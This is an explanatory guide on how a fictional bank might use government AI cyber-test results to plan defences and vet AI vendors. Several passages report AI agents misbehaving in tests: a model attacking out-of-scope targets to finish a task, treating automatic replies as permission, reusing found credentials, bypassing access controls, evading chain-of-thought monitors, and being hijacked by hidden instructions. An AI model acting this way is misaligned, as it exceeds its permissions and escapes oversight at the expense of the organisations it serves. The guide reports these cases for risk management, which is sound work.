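| Administration | Three separately run sections, dedicated workstation | One team runs everything, mostly from everyday laptops | Weaker |
| Internal traffic | Signed or encrypted | The same, except on 40 old servers | Slightly weaker |
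| Automated protection | On the machines | On all machines except the old servers | Slightly weaker |
| Credential Guard | Off | On for laptops and newer servers | Stronger |
| Patches | At least two months behind | About six weeks behind | Slightly stronger |
| People watching | Nobody | Staff from 8am to 8pm on weekdays | Stronger for 60 hours a week |
| Cloud services | None | Staff log in through a cloud provider | No evidence |
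| Size | Small, no old systems | 6,000 machines, some of them forgotten | Unclear |

One weak control can be enough for an attacker, and some controls matter far more than others, so the rows can't simply be added up and called a draw. The "no evidence" row doesn't show whether Calderbrook's cloud login system is safe or unsafe, because the test had no such system to attack.

The row about people watching probably matters most. According to Diario TI, Haigh said that attacks like these would be detectable, but that this helps only if defenders react in time. The testing company Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in most areas but hardly at all in evasion, where it scored 52% to Sol's 51%. The ability to hide seems to have improved less than the ability to break in, so monitoring helps a bank more than a comparison of attack scores would suggest.

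Calderbrook has people watching for only 60 of the 168 hours in a week, and nobody reads an alert for the 60 hours between 8pm on Friday and 8am on Monday. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and the slower GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6, so either would fit well within that gap. Both are too long for a 12-hour weekday night, but GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took only a little over five hours. These comparisons assume that an attack on Calderbrook would take as long as one on Zero Energy. It could take longer, because the bank has many more machines to explore, or less time, because its administrators are careless with their laptops.

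### Which attacks have become more plausible

The security manager next takes the attack scenarios from the bank's existing risk analysis and asks what an attacker would need for each. She raises a scenario's rating only if the test provides evidence about one of those needs.

One scenario starts on a Friday evening with malicious software on a contractor's laptop, and the attacker must gain administrator control before anyone notices. Zero Energy strongly supports this scenario, since the models started inside the network with no login and had nobody to interrupt them. She moves it to the top of the list.

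In another scenario, an outsider breaks in through the bank's website. Zero Energy is little help here, because the misconfigured router let the models skip the outward-facing machines. She therefore doesn't use the test to adjust her rating of this scenario, but she raises it somewhat because of real attacks in the autumn that used the hacking tool ARTEX.

A criminal with administrator control might also send false payments. AISI's test stopped at the administrator's password, so it did not show that a model could navigate a payment system and its approval rules. But it is now more plausible that an attacker could gain administrator control, and the bank can check whether its payment approvals would still work against someone who had it. The approvals offer little protection if an administrator can create two new users and have one approve the other's payments.

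The bank also worries about callers who impersonate the finance director and ask for an urgent transfer. Zero Energy had no employees to deceive, so the manager leaves this scenario unchanged.

She ranks the scenarios rather than giving them percentages. Saying that the contractor scenario has risen from 2% to 7% a year would look more exact, but neither number would come from a measurement.

### A date to be ready by

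OpenAI's safeguards protect Calderbrook only until open-weight models catch up. In July, AISI measured their lag at four to seven months. If the same lag held for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, a comparable open-weight model would arrive between January and April 2027.

The lag may not hold, and Haigh said only that such models would probably appear "during 2027". But even if the lag returns to ten months, the upper end of AISI's estimates for most of 2025, Calderbrook would gain little, because the open model would still arrive in July 2027. The bank also has little reason to wait for open models to match the faster GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, because the older model is already fast enough to finish in a weekend.

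The security manager therefore plans for the early end of the range and divides the work by how long it takes. By the end of January, someone will be on call every night and weekend with the authority to disconnect part of the network without asking a director. By April, administrators will have separate workstations. Replacing the 40 old servers will take until the autumn, so in the meantime the bank cuts them off from everything that does not need them.

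If the open model arrives in July after all, Calderbrook will have started paying for weekend cover a few months early. That is a small loss, especially as the cover also helps against attackers who don't use AI.

### Five hundred findings a month

Calderbrook also uses an AI model to search its own systems for vulnerabilities. Suppose that this produces 500 findings a month and that staff can fix 300. Starting from no backlog, and with both rates constant, the number of unfixed findings after six months is:

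$$(500 - 300) \times 6 = 1{,}200$$

If the bank added a second scanner that raised the findings to 700 a month, the backlog would double from 1,200 to 2,400, because the number of repairs would stay the same. If the bank could instead find and train enough new engineers in time to fix another 100 findings a month, the backlog would fall to 600.

The order of repair matters more than either. If staff work through the findings in order of arrival, one that arrives at the end of month six waits four months while they fix the 1,200 ahead of it. If 40 of each month's 500 findings could help an attacker reach the payment system, and staff always fix those first, they wait only days and take up 40 of the month's 300 repairs. The backlog still reaches 1,200, but the findings in it matter much less. Triage, the sorting of findings by urgency, is therefore worth more to Calderbrook than further scanning.

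If the bank sorted by severity rating alone, it would pick the wrong 40. Firms told the FCA that frontier models can chain vulnerabilities, combining several minor flaws into one serious attack route. At Calderbrook, a staff directory might reveal which account runs the nightly backups, a badly configured server might expose that account's password, and the same password might work on an administrator's machine. Each flaw would get a low or medium rating, yet together they give an attacker control of the network. The easiest way for the bank to break the chain is to change the password.

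The FCA suggests that firms rank findings by how easily an attacker could exploit them, how exposed the system is, whether the flaw could form part of a chain, what other controls limit the damage, and which business services would suffer. Chaining also helps explain why the European Central Bank asked banks to look for even minor vulnerabilities. A bank needs to know about minor flaws to see how they could be chained, though it doesn't need to repair every one.

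Calderbrook can also remove findings without repairing each one. If an old server accounts for 60 findings and only four people still use it, switching it off saves a fifth of a month's repairs.

Even an urgent patch can break the system it is meant to protect. The ESRB cites the CrowdStrike incident of July 2024, when a security company's faulty update crashed computers around the world and cost the largest US companies an estimated $5 billion or more. Testing every patch thoroughly avoids this but leaves a bank vulnerable for longer.

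Attackers also find flaws by studying the patches that fix them. The ESRB warns of "unpatchable time windows", in which attackers can turn a patch into an exploit faster than a bank can test and install it. If attackers needed five hours and Calderbrook needed 24, the bank would be exposed for 19 hours. During that time it would have to disconnect the system, switch off the faulty function, or have someone watch the system closely.

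### When to look again

An analysis like this goes out of date quickly, and a bank that reviews its risks once a year could miss two or three generations of models. Calderbrook's security manager therefore writes down the events that would reopen it:

- AISI publishes results from the next version of Zero Energy. Mathur reports that it will have better isolation and will test models from both outside and inside the network. Success from outside would raise the website scenario.
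- An open-weight model solves Zero Energy. The readiness date would then have arrived, whatever the calendar said.
- A government body tests a model against a live security team. If the team stopped most attacks, weekend cover would look like even better value. If it did not, the bank would have to rely more on isolation and recovery.
- Investigators find criminals using previously unknown flaws that a model discovered.
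- Calderbrook itself changes, for example by buying another bank or moving its payment system to the cloud.

She also sets a review for the end of March in case none of these events happens. Each event needs a named person to watch for it, or everyone will assume someone else is checking AISI's website.

### Penetration tests and board papers

A bank can test some of what AISI's ranges leave out by hiring people to attack it. In a threat-led penetration test, specialists attack a bank's live systems without most of its staff knowing beforehand. They imitate a likely attacker, chosen using evidence about who attacks banks and how. CBEST is the Bank of England's scheme for such tests, and DORA requires the EU's more important financial firms to have one at least every three years.

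Government results can form part of that evidence. After Zero Energy, Calderbrook could ask its testers to start late on a Friday from a contractor's laptop, without an administrator's login, and try to gain administrator control by Saturday afternoon. An older test plan might have allowed them several weeks, on the assumption that a criminal would move slowly.

The most useful measurements are the times when the first alert appears, when someone reads it, and when someone cuts the intruder off. If the alert appears at 10pm on Friday and an analyst reads it at 8am on Monday, the delay is 58 hours, and better detection software would not shorten it.

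Skilled people working to the same timetable can show whether the bank would react fast enough, so the testers don't have to use a frontier model for this. Some agents overstepped their instructions in AISI's tests in July, which is a reason to be careful about running one on a live payment system.

If the length of hacking task that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow about 200-fold in the three years between one DORA test and the next. Even much slower growth would justify smaller tests in between. Regulators might not choose a mid-sized bank like Calderbrook for CBEST at all, in which case it would have to arrange its own tests.

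Board members need far less detail than the security team, but they need the test conditions that affect their decision. Calderbrook's security manager could write that a model took control of a well-protected test network in about 15 hours when nobody was watching, that nobody watches Calderbrook's network for 60 hours every weekend, and that round-the-clock cover would cost £450,000 a year (an invented figure). Writing that "AI can now hack any company in 15 hours" would mislead the board because it leaves out the test conditions.

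The FCA suggests that firms distinguish between observed risks, evidence from the firm, and more speculative scenarios. In the board paper, the ARTEX attacks on financial institutions would be an observed risk. The 58-hour delay in Calderbrook's penetration test would be evidence from the firm. The arrival of an open model comparable to Astra by April would be speculative, and the paper should label it that way even though the timetable depends on it.

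### The Bank of England's 2027 stress test

The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) set out plans for a wider exercise. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank will include threats from frontier AI in its 2027 operational resilience stress test, which examines how financial firms would respond to a sophisticated cyber incident and the resulting disruption. The Bank is also preparing an exercise in which financial authorities practise coordinating their response to several cyber incidents at once. According to the Turkish newspaper Sözcü's *İngiltere Merkez Bankası'ndan piyasalara uyarı geldi*, the November report warned that AI agents and open-weight models had increased the cyber threat to financial stability.

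A stress test of this kind starts where Zero Energy ended. AISI asked whether a model could take control of a network, and the Bank wants to know whether customers could still make payments afterwards. A firm preparing for the stress test should therefore assume that the attacker succeeds and work out how long it would take to rebuild its administrator accounts, check that its backups are clean, and restart its most important services in the right order.

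The government results can make that preparation more realistic. They suggest that the attack may be over by the time the crisis team first meets, and that several banks could be attacked at once, since an attacker who can run one copy of a model for $168 can run 50 for $8,400. Simultaneous attacks would cause trouble for plans that rely on outside help. If Calderbrook buys its weekend cover from a security company that serves 30 other banks, it should ask how many of them the company could help on the same Saturday.

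Calderbrook may not take part in the stress test, but it could still run its own rehearsal using whatever scenario the Bank publishes.

### Misreading the results

The commonest mistake is probably to read a score as the probability of a breach. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy every time, but that doesn't mean that a bank faces a 100% chance of a break-in. For an attack on a bank to succeed within a year, someone has to try, get in, reach the goal, and avoid being stopped. Each probability below assumes that the earlier stages have happened:

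$$P(\text{breach}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{entry}) \times P(\text{goal}) \times P(\text{not stopped})$$

AISI measured only the third of these, and only on one network. With invented values of 30%, 20%, 100% and 50%, the chance of a breach is 3%. Raising the chance of entry from 20% to 60% would make it 9%, while lowering the model's success rate from 100% to 60% would make it 1.8%. In this example, a plausible error in the chance of entry, which AISI did not measure, changes the result more than a large drop in the success rate, which it did measure. *When AI leaves the lab*, a UK government article on testing frontier models in its own cyber defence, similarly warns that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of real-world use.

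The opposite mistake is to treat a model's failure as proof of safety. Irregular saw no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets. AISI then reported that the same model had solved its hardened range in every completed run. The two findings are compatible because the targets were different and "hardened" has no fixed meaning. But a bank that had been reassured by Irregular's assessment would have had to reconsider within months.

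GPT-5.6 Sol is an even better warning because it failed every attempt at Zero Energy, yet was one of two OpenAI models behind the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. *When machines attack* describes how the agents exploited an unknown flaw, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to run code on Hugging Face's systems. The other model was unreleased and more capable, so it is unclear how much Sol contributed. Even so, a bank should not conclude from Sol's score on Zero Energy that it could safely ignore an attacker using Sol.

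A bank that waits for better evidence, such as a test against a live security team, may get it too late. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian that AISI had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer", as Engadget reports. If a new range with live defenders took five months to build, as Zero Energy did, open models could catch up with GPT-6 Astra before AISI had any results.

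A bank has little reason to delay weekend cover, separate administrator workstations or tested backups, because they would be worth having even if AISI's results turned out to overstate the threat. Waiting makes sense for expensive measures that depend on details nobody knows yet, such as redesigning a whole network around one model's methods.

### Is existing risk management enough?

*When machines attack* reports that some large financial institutions think they can manage frontier AI within their existing risk management, while others think it could threaten the whole system. The paper leans towards the first view, arguing that authorities do not have to start from scratch because international standards already cover governance, patching, suppliers, response and recovery. Haigh's advice also supports this view, since a good security manager would have recommended every measure in it five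 years ago.

This view has practical advantages. A bank that already has an inventory of its systems and a rehearsed recovery plan can improve both without first deciding who runs a separate AI risk programme, which may take six months. New AI rules might also distract small banks from installing patches they have neglected for years.

The ESRB replies that frontier models could find more serious flaws than banks can assess one by one, and could remove much of the time attackers need to write an exploit. Banks typically assess each serious vulnerability individually, which works because people used to find critical flaws in commercial software fairly rarely. Defenders have also relied on having time to respond. A software maker often gets up to 90 days to prepare a patch before anyone publishes the flaw, and attackers then used to need more time to write an exploit. If the ESRB is right,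 telling banks to do the same work faster is not enough, because a committee that takes an hour over each flaw cannot assess 500 a month.

Both sides recommend much the same controls, so they disagree mainly about whether a bank's procedures can cope. The ESRB has the stronger case on that point, and firms' accounts to the FCA support it. CMORG, an industry forum, says in its guidance that the necessary controls are largely established, but it expects repair times to shrink from weeks to days and sometimes hours. A bank could hardly achieve that without changing how it works. It might have to approve certain kinds of patch in advance, automate much of the testing, and take services down on a weekday afternoon. The Institute of International Finance, an industry body, argues that people should accept more planned downtime as a sign of good security.

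The ESRB also points out that when a flaw is in shared software, even a bank with excellent procedures may have to wait for someone else to write the patch. Calderbrook cannot repair its supplier's payment software, but it can ask how quickly the supplier repairs flaws, put a deadline for repairs in the next contract, and prepare to run for a day or two without that supplier.

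## What do the results tell a bank about a model it buys?

Government test results show a bank what a model could do for an attacker. They give very little information about how the finished product will behave with the bank's own data, passwords and payment systems. They also don't certify that a product has met a published standard. AISI sets no pass mark, and crossing the classified American threshold means that a model is dangerous. A model sold as "government-tested" may have broken into every network the testers gave it.

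The value of a high score also depends on what the bank will use the model for. Calderbrook, the fictional bank, might want one model to search its code for flaws and another to answer customers' questions about mortgages. A high score for hacking is a good reason to choose a model for the first job, but it doesn't help with the second, where the bank needs to know whether a customer could talk the model into revealing someone else's balance.

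### The tested system and the purchased one

The version on sale may differ from the version tested. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that, after AISI published the Zero Energy results, OpenAI said AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that the released model had stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests. A bank cannot tell from this statement whether the model itself also changed.

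AISI had also switched the safeguards off, as it usually does. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* notes that neither Mythos 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale in the configuration AISI used in July. Developers test this way too. The jailbreak results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) come from the model without its production filters, so they measure only one layer of protection. A buyer also gets the other layers, though these can fail.

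Buyers can easily overlook the harness. A bank might buy fraud-detection software from a company that built its own harness around GPT-6 Astra, without ever dealing with OpenAI. OpenAI also puts the model into new products. On September 29, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, it added an appendix to the system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. A test of Astra in AISI's harness gives little information about how an agent like that would behave after a month of unattended work.

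The permissions a bank gives a model may matter most. On Zero Energy the models had to break in without a login, but a bank gives its agent one on the first day. PYMNTS points out that a federal assessment cannot show what happens once a bank connects a model to its own credentials, payment software, customer data and approval rules.

Products and the evidence about them also change after the sale. OpenAI logged six changes to the Astra card in September, and a bank that filed the card on launch day had an outdated copy within a week. One change corrected health scores from a misconfigured test. OpenAI also warns in the card that its scores for older models may come from later versions of those models.

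Government testers can examine a finished product. In July 2025, CAISI looked for security holes in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the team found two new vulnerabilities, which at first seemed useless to an attacker. CAISI then combined them with hidden instructions that hijacked the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. It let the attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites she had logged into. For a bank whose employees log into payment systems, this finding is far more useful than a score on a cyber range, but it applies only to the product as it was that summer.

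### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model as two products at the same price. Claude Fable 5 was sold to the general public, while Claude Mythos 5 was limited to a vetted group of security teams and operators of critical infrastructure. The Hacker News (2026) explains that when Fable 5's filters flag a request about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation (training another model on its answers), the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Mythos 5 answers its vetted users' cyber requests itself.

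The filters are separate from the model. Nachez reports in *Same model, different safeguards* that Anthropic describes them as a configuration layer that runs when a customer uses the model and does not change its weights, the numbers learned in training. The title of Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is therefore a little misleading, because Fable 5 still has the capabilities that its filters restrict.

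A capability test of Mythos 5 would show a Fable 5 customer what someone who got past the filters could do, but it would overstate what the customer's own staff could get from the product. AISI's July incident is harder to apply to Fable 5. Mythos 5 took most of the unsanctioned actions, and Fable 5 may well have the same tendencies, since the underlying model is the same. But Fable 5's filters might have passed the hacking task to Opus 4.8 before any unsanctioned actions began.

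The split also affects a bank that uses Fable 5 for defence. Suppose Calderbrook asks it to search the payment software for flaws and is told there are none. If the filters flagged the request, that answer came from Opus 4.8. Anthropic tells users when this happens, according to *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, but the message may go unread if the search runs automatically overnight. The bank should therefore record which model gave each answer.

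Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* cites Anthropic's figure that the switch happens in under 5% of sessions. That figure is an average across all customers, and the rate is presumably much higher for a security team that asks about vulnerabilities all day. Forrester also notes that Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days, which a bank has to consider before it sends customer records to either product.

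A product's safeguards can change while its name stays the same. Anthropic added a safeguard to Fable 5 during the export-control episode, so a bank that had tested the product's refusals in early June would have needed to retest them.

### Attacks that nobody asked for

OpenAI divides the cyber risk from GPT-6 Astra into misuse by malicious people and unauthorised actions by the model. A bank that gives an agent access to its systems also has to worry about what the agent might do unprompted, which AISI studied in September 2026.

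*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) tested models on difficult hacking puzzles in a simulation. Other AI models simulated the computers and people the tested model dealt with, so nothing it did could reach the real world. The instructions named the networks it was allowed to attack. In most scenarios, it also received a summary of earlier attempts, all of which had failed. Internet access appeared to have been left on by accident.

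Souly and colleagues tested whether the model would attack outsiders to solve its puzzle. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker slips harmful code into software that the real target uses. The prompts did not suggest such an attack. The researchers ran each of 100 scenarios up to five times, with a limit of 200 turns per run.

The pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber classifiers off, reached the most serious stage in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol reached it in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios, never did. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes these runs as completed attacks. Souly and colleagues more cautiously describe the stage as an attempt to deliver harmful code, and they include cases where the simulated owner of the software refused the code.

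AISI wrote the scenarios to provoke this behaviour, so the 29.2% figure does not estimate how often Astra would misbehave in ordinary work. Astra often suspected that it was in a simulation, and sometimes gave that as its reason for attacking. This weakens the evidence but does not invalidate it, because Astra attacked some targets that it had earlier called probably real, and some of its suspicions were wrong. In one case, it miscounted a 64-character string as 63 characters and concluded that the string was fake.

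Clearer instructions helped a great deal. AISI added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the ten scenarios that had most often provoked attacks in early testing. Astra then reached the most serious stage in 4 of 49 runs (about 8%), compared with 26 of 50 (52%) without the sentence. Even 8% would be far too high for an agent with access to a bank's payments.

In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to do something specific in 82% of runs. It always received the same automatic reply, which told it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this as permission, sometimes after noting that the reply was probably automatic.

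OpenAI's own tests produced the opposite ranking. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from inside the company, Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Both findings can be right, because most coding tasks have an ordinary solution, while in AISI's puzzles the model got stuck and could proceed only by doing something forbidden. Astra may behave better than Sol in routine work and worse when it cannot finish a task within the rules.

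Even the lower rate would matter to a busy bank. Astra's 34 flags work out to about one in every 1,600 tasks, so if Calderbrook's agents did 2,000 tasks a day at that rate, they would be flagged slightly more than once a day. The flagged actions would also worry a bank. In one case Astra used a service's login details to read Slack messages. In another it bypassed an application's access controls and created users directly in the database, and an intruder could defeat Calderbrook's payment approvals the same way.

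### What to let an agent do

Suppose Calderbrook uses an agent to match incoming payments to invoices, and the agent cannot open a file because its account lacks permission. If it behaved as Astra did in the simulation, it might look for another password that works. The bank should therefore tell the agent exactly which systems it may use and that everything else is off limits, but should not rely on the agent to obey.

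The stronger controls work whatever the agent decides. Its account can read the invoices and the ledger but cannot change anything, no other passwords are stored where it can find them, and it has no open internet access. The payment system refuses any transfer that a named employee has not approved. If the agent asks for permission, the harness pauses the job until a person answers. An automatic reply of "use your best judgement" would keep the work going overnight, but AISI's results show that a model can treat that reply as permission.

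Outsiders may also try to steer the agent, for example by hiding instructions in an invoice. OpenAI reports that in its own tests, resistance to such attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. If that rate held at the bank, a criminal who sent 1,000 such invoices would succeed about twice. The bank should plan for some attacks to succeed, and the same limits on the agent's account would reduce the damage.

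OpenAI monitors customers' tool-using work with Astra for signs that the model is misbehaving. But according to the system card, Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that these monitors read. When testers told Astra to evade the company's internal monitors, it sometimes succeeded. The bank should therefore keep its own record of every file the agent opens and every change it makes, since that record doesn't depend on what the agent writes about its intentions.

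### The Bank of England on harnesses

The Bank of England's *Frontier AI*, published on September 2, 2026, summarises what firms in the Bank's Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum said about using frontier models for cyber defence. It sets no new supervisory expectations. The Bank uses "harness" broadly, to include the tools, workflows, controls, data and computing environment around a model.

The article's main message is that firms' benefits may depend as much on the harness as on the model. It includes no measurements to support this, but AISI's finding that a better harness raises a model's score does. Firms described harnesses in which several specialised agents each look for one kind of vulnerability and check one another's findings before a person sees them.

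A vendor's harness may work well with the vendor's own model, but the bank may see little of how the harness works. A bank that builds its own harness needs engineers to maintain it. Some vendors' tools may also run on several models, so the bank may not know which model did a given piece of work, or which government results apply to it.

The article describes a coordinating layer that sends each job to a suitable tool. For example, one tool might find flaws and another check them. The layer makes it easier to replace a supplier. A bank with such a layer could have moved its work to another model when the June export control took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline.

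Firms also have to decide how much to show a model. It finds more with access to source code and network plans, but an attacker would want to steal those. The Bank reports that firms generally regard putting a model into live networks as riskier, particularly with its cyber safeguards removed, and are trying isolated copies instead. Isolation also has limits. In April, AISI reported that an agent in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) had worked out the institute's name and a human operator's identity, despite AISI's precautions.

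The Bank's warning about staff also applies to suppliers. Some have fewer engineers than the large firms they serve, so they may struggle to fix the flaws AI finds in their software. The Bank of England's page on the forum, *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)* (2026), says some of its material will become outdated.

### Questions for the vendor

A bank can find out how much a government test is worth to it by asking five questions.

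| Question | What a good answer contains |
|---|---|
| Which model did the testers examine? | The exact version and date, whether safeguards were on, and every known difference from the product on sale |
| Who tested it? | The name of the body, how long it had, and whether it saw the whole product or only the model |
| What did they find? | Results with the number of attempts, the token budget and the failures, preferably in the testers' own report |
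| What changed afterwards? | Each fix with its date, and evidence that someone tested the fix |
| What triggers a retest? | A written list, such as a new version, weaker safeguards or new tools, and a promise to tell the customer |

A vendor that says only "Our models are tested by the UK government" has not fully answered any of these questions. A vendor that builds on someone else's model may have to pass some questions on to the developer, and it should say when it does. It should also answer for its own part of the product, because AISI will not have seen its harness. Mondaq reports that some financial firms already ask suppliers how they use AI to find flaws in their own software, how they check the findings and tell customers, and whether they can fix the flaws quickly.

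A developer whose model went through the classified American assessment may know the findings but be unable to share them. The bank can still ask whether and when an assessment took place, which version it covered, and whether the safeguards changed as a result. Some of those answers may also be confidential, but the developer should at least say which questions it cannot answer.

The bank should treat a secret test result as missing evidence, neither good nor bad. It can look for public results on the same model, pay specialists to attack the product in a copy of the bank's systems, and limit the agent's permissions until it knows more. The contract can require the vendor to tell the bank promptly about new versions, changed safeguards and any government restriction on the model. If the vendor refuses all of this, the bank would have to rely on a test whose result it cannot see.

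### Third-party and model-risk rules

Banks already have duties that bear on these questions. In its 2021 statement on outsourcing, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, told them to judge whether the information in a supplier's certificates is adequate, and not to treat a certificate's existence as sufficient proof. A government test does not certify a model, so its results deserve at least as much scepticism.

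DORA, a binding EU law, requires a bank to assess a technology supplier before signing a contract (Article 28) and lists what the contract must contain (Article 30). If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also include rights to inspect and audit the supplier and arrangements for leaving it. A bank could use these provisions to demand notice of a new model version, although DORA does not mention AI models.

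US federal banking agencies said in their 2023 guidance on third parties that a bank remains responsible for work it hands to others, and that they expect closer checks where the activity is riskier. The guidance does not have the force of law.

Rules on model risk fit the agent less well. Regulators wrote them mainly for models such as credit scores, where a bank can compare predictions with what borrowers later did. The American guidance of 2011 covered purchased models but defined a model as a method that produces quantitative estimates, a poor description of an agent that writes code or moves files. The British principles of 2023 allow for qualitative outputs, but regulators addressed them to banks with permission to use internal models for their capital requirements, and Calderbrook may not be one of those banks. A bank should ask its supervisor which current text covers the agent. Meanwhile,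 it should keep a record of each model version it uses and test again when the version changes.

All these main texts are older than AISI, and none of them asks a bank to buy only models that a government has tested.

### Will buyers demand a government test?

PYMNTS predicted in August that the voluntary American assessment could become a procurement requirement. Banks and insurers already ask technology suppliers for security reviews, penetration tests and compliance certificates, and they could add the assessment to their questionnaires with almost no effort. The SOC 2 report, an auditor's account of a company's security controls, is a precedent. Many corporate customers insist that software companies commission one, although no general law requires it.

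Pressure on buyers is also growing. Pinsent Masons' *Frontier AI cyber risk warnings grow louder as GPT-6 Astra is released* describes an open letter of August 27 in which more than 100 organisations told businesses to "raise the security bar for what you buy". The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, which sell AI tools for defence. Andrew Bailey, writing to G20 finance ministers and central bankers as chair of the Financial Stability Board, stressed the need for resilience among the technology suppliers the financial system depends on. A compliance manager quoted by Mondaq expects British supervisors to become more demanding.

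These are reasons to expect banks to be stricter buyers in general. In Pinsent Masons' account, neither the letter nor Bailey tells banks to require a government test, and the FCA and the Bank of England both said their September publications set no new expectations. PYMNTS names no bank that has made the assessment a condition of purchase, and warns that the programme could become a mere formality for vendors.

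A customer can usually read a SOC 2 report under a confidentiality agreement, but a bank that required the classified assessment could never see it. The requirement would also rule out open-weight models, which the framework reportedly exempts, even if the bank wanted to run one on its own servers to keep customer data in-house. And a bank of Calderbrook's size has little power to set terms for OpenAI, though a group of the largest banks might be able to.

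Banks will therefore probably ask about government testing routinely well before they make a particular answer a condition of purchase. That could change if officials published summaries of their findings, or if a supervisor named the assessment in its guidance. Until then, a bank would do better to require disclosure of whatever testing has taken place than to require a particular answer. A disclosure rule would not exclude open-weight models, some of which, such as Kimi K3, have more public evidence than the classified scheme provides for American models.
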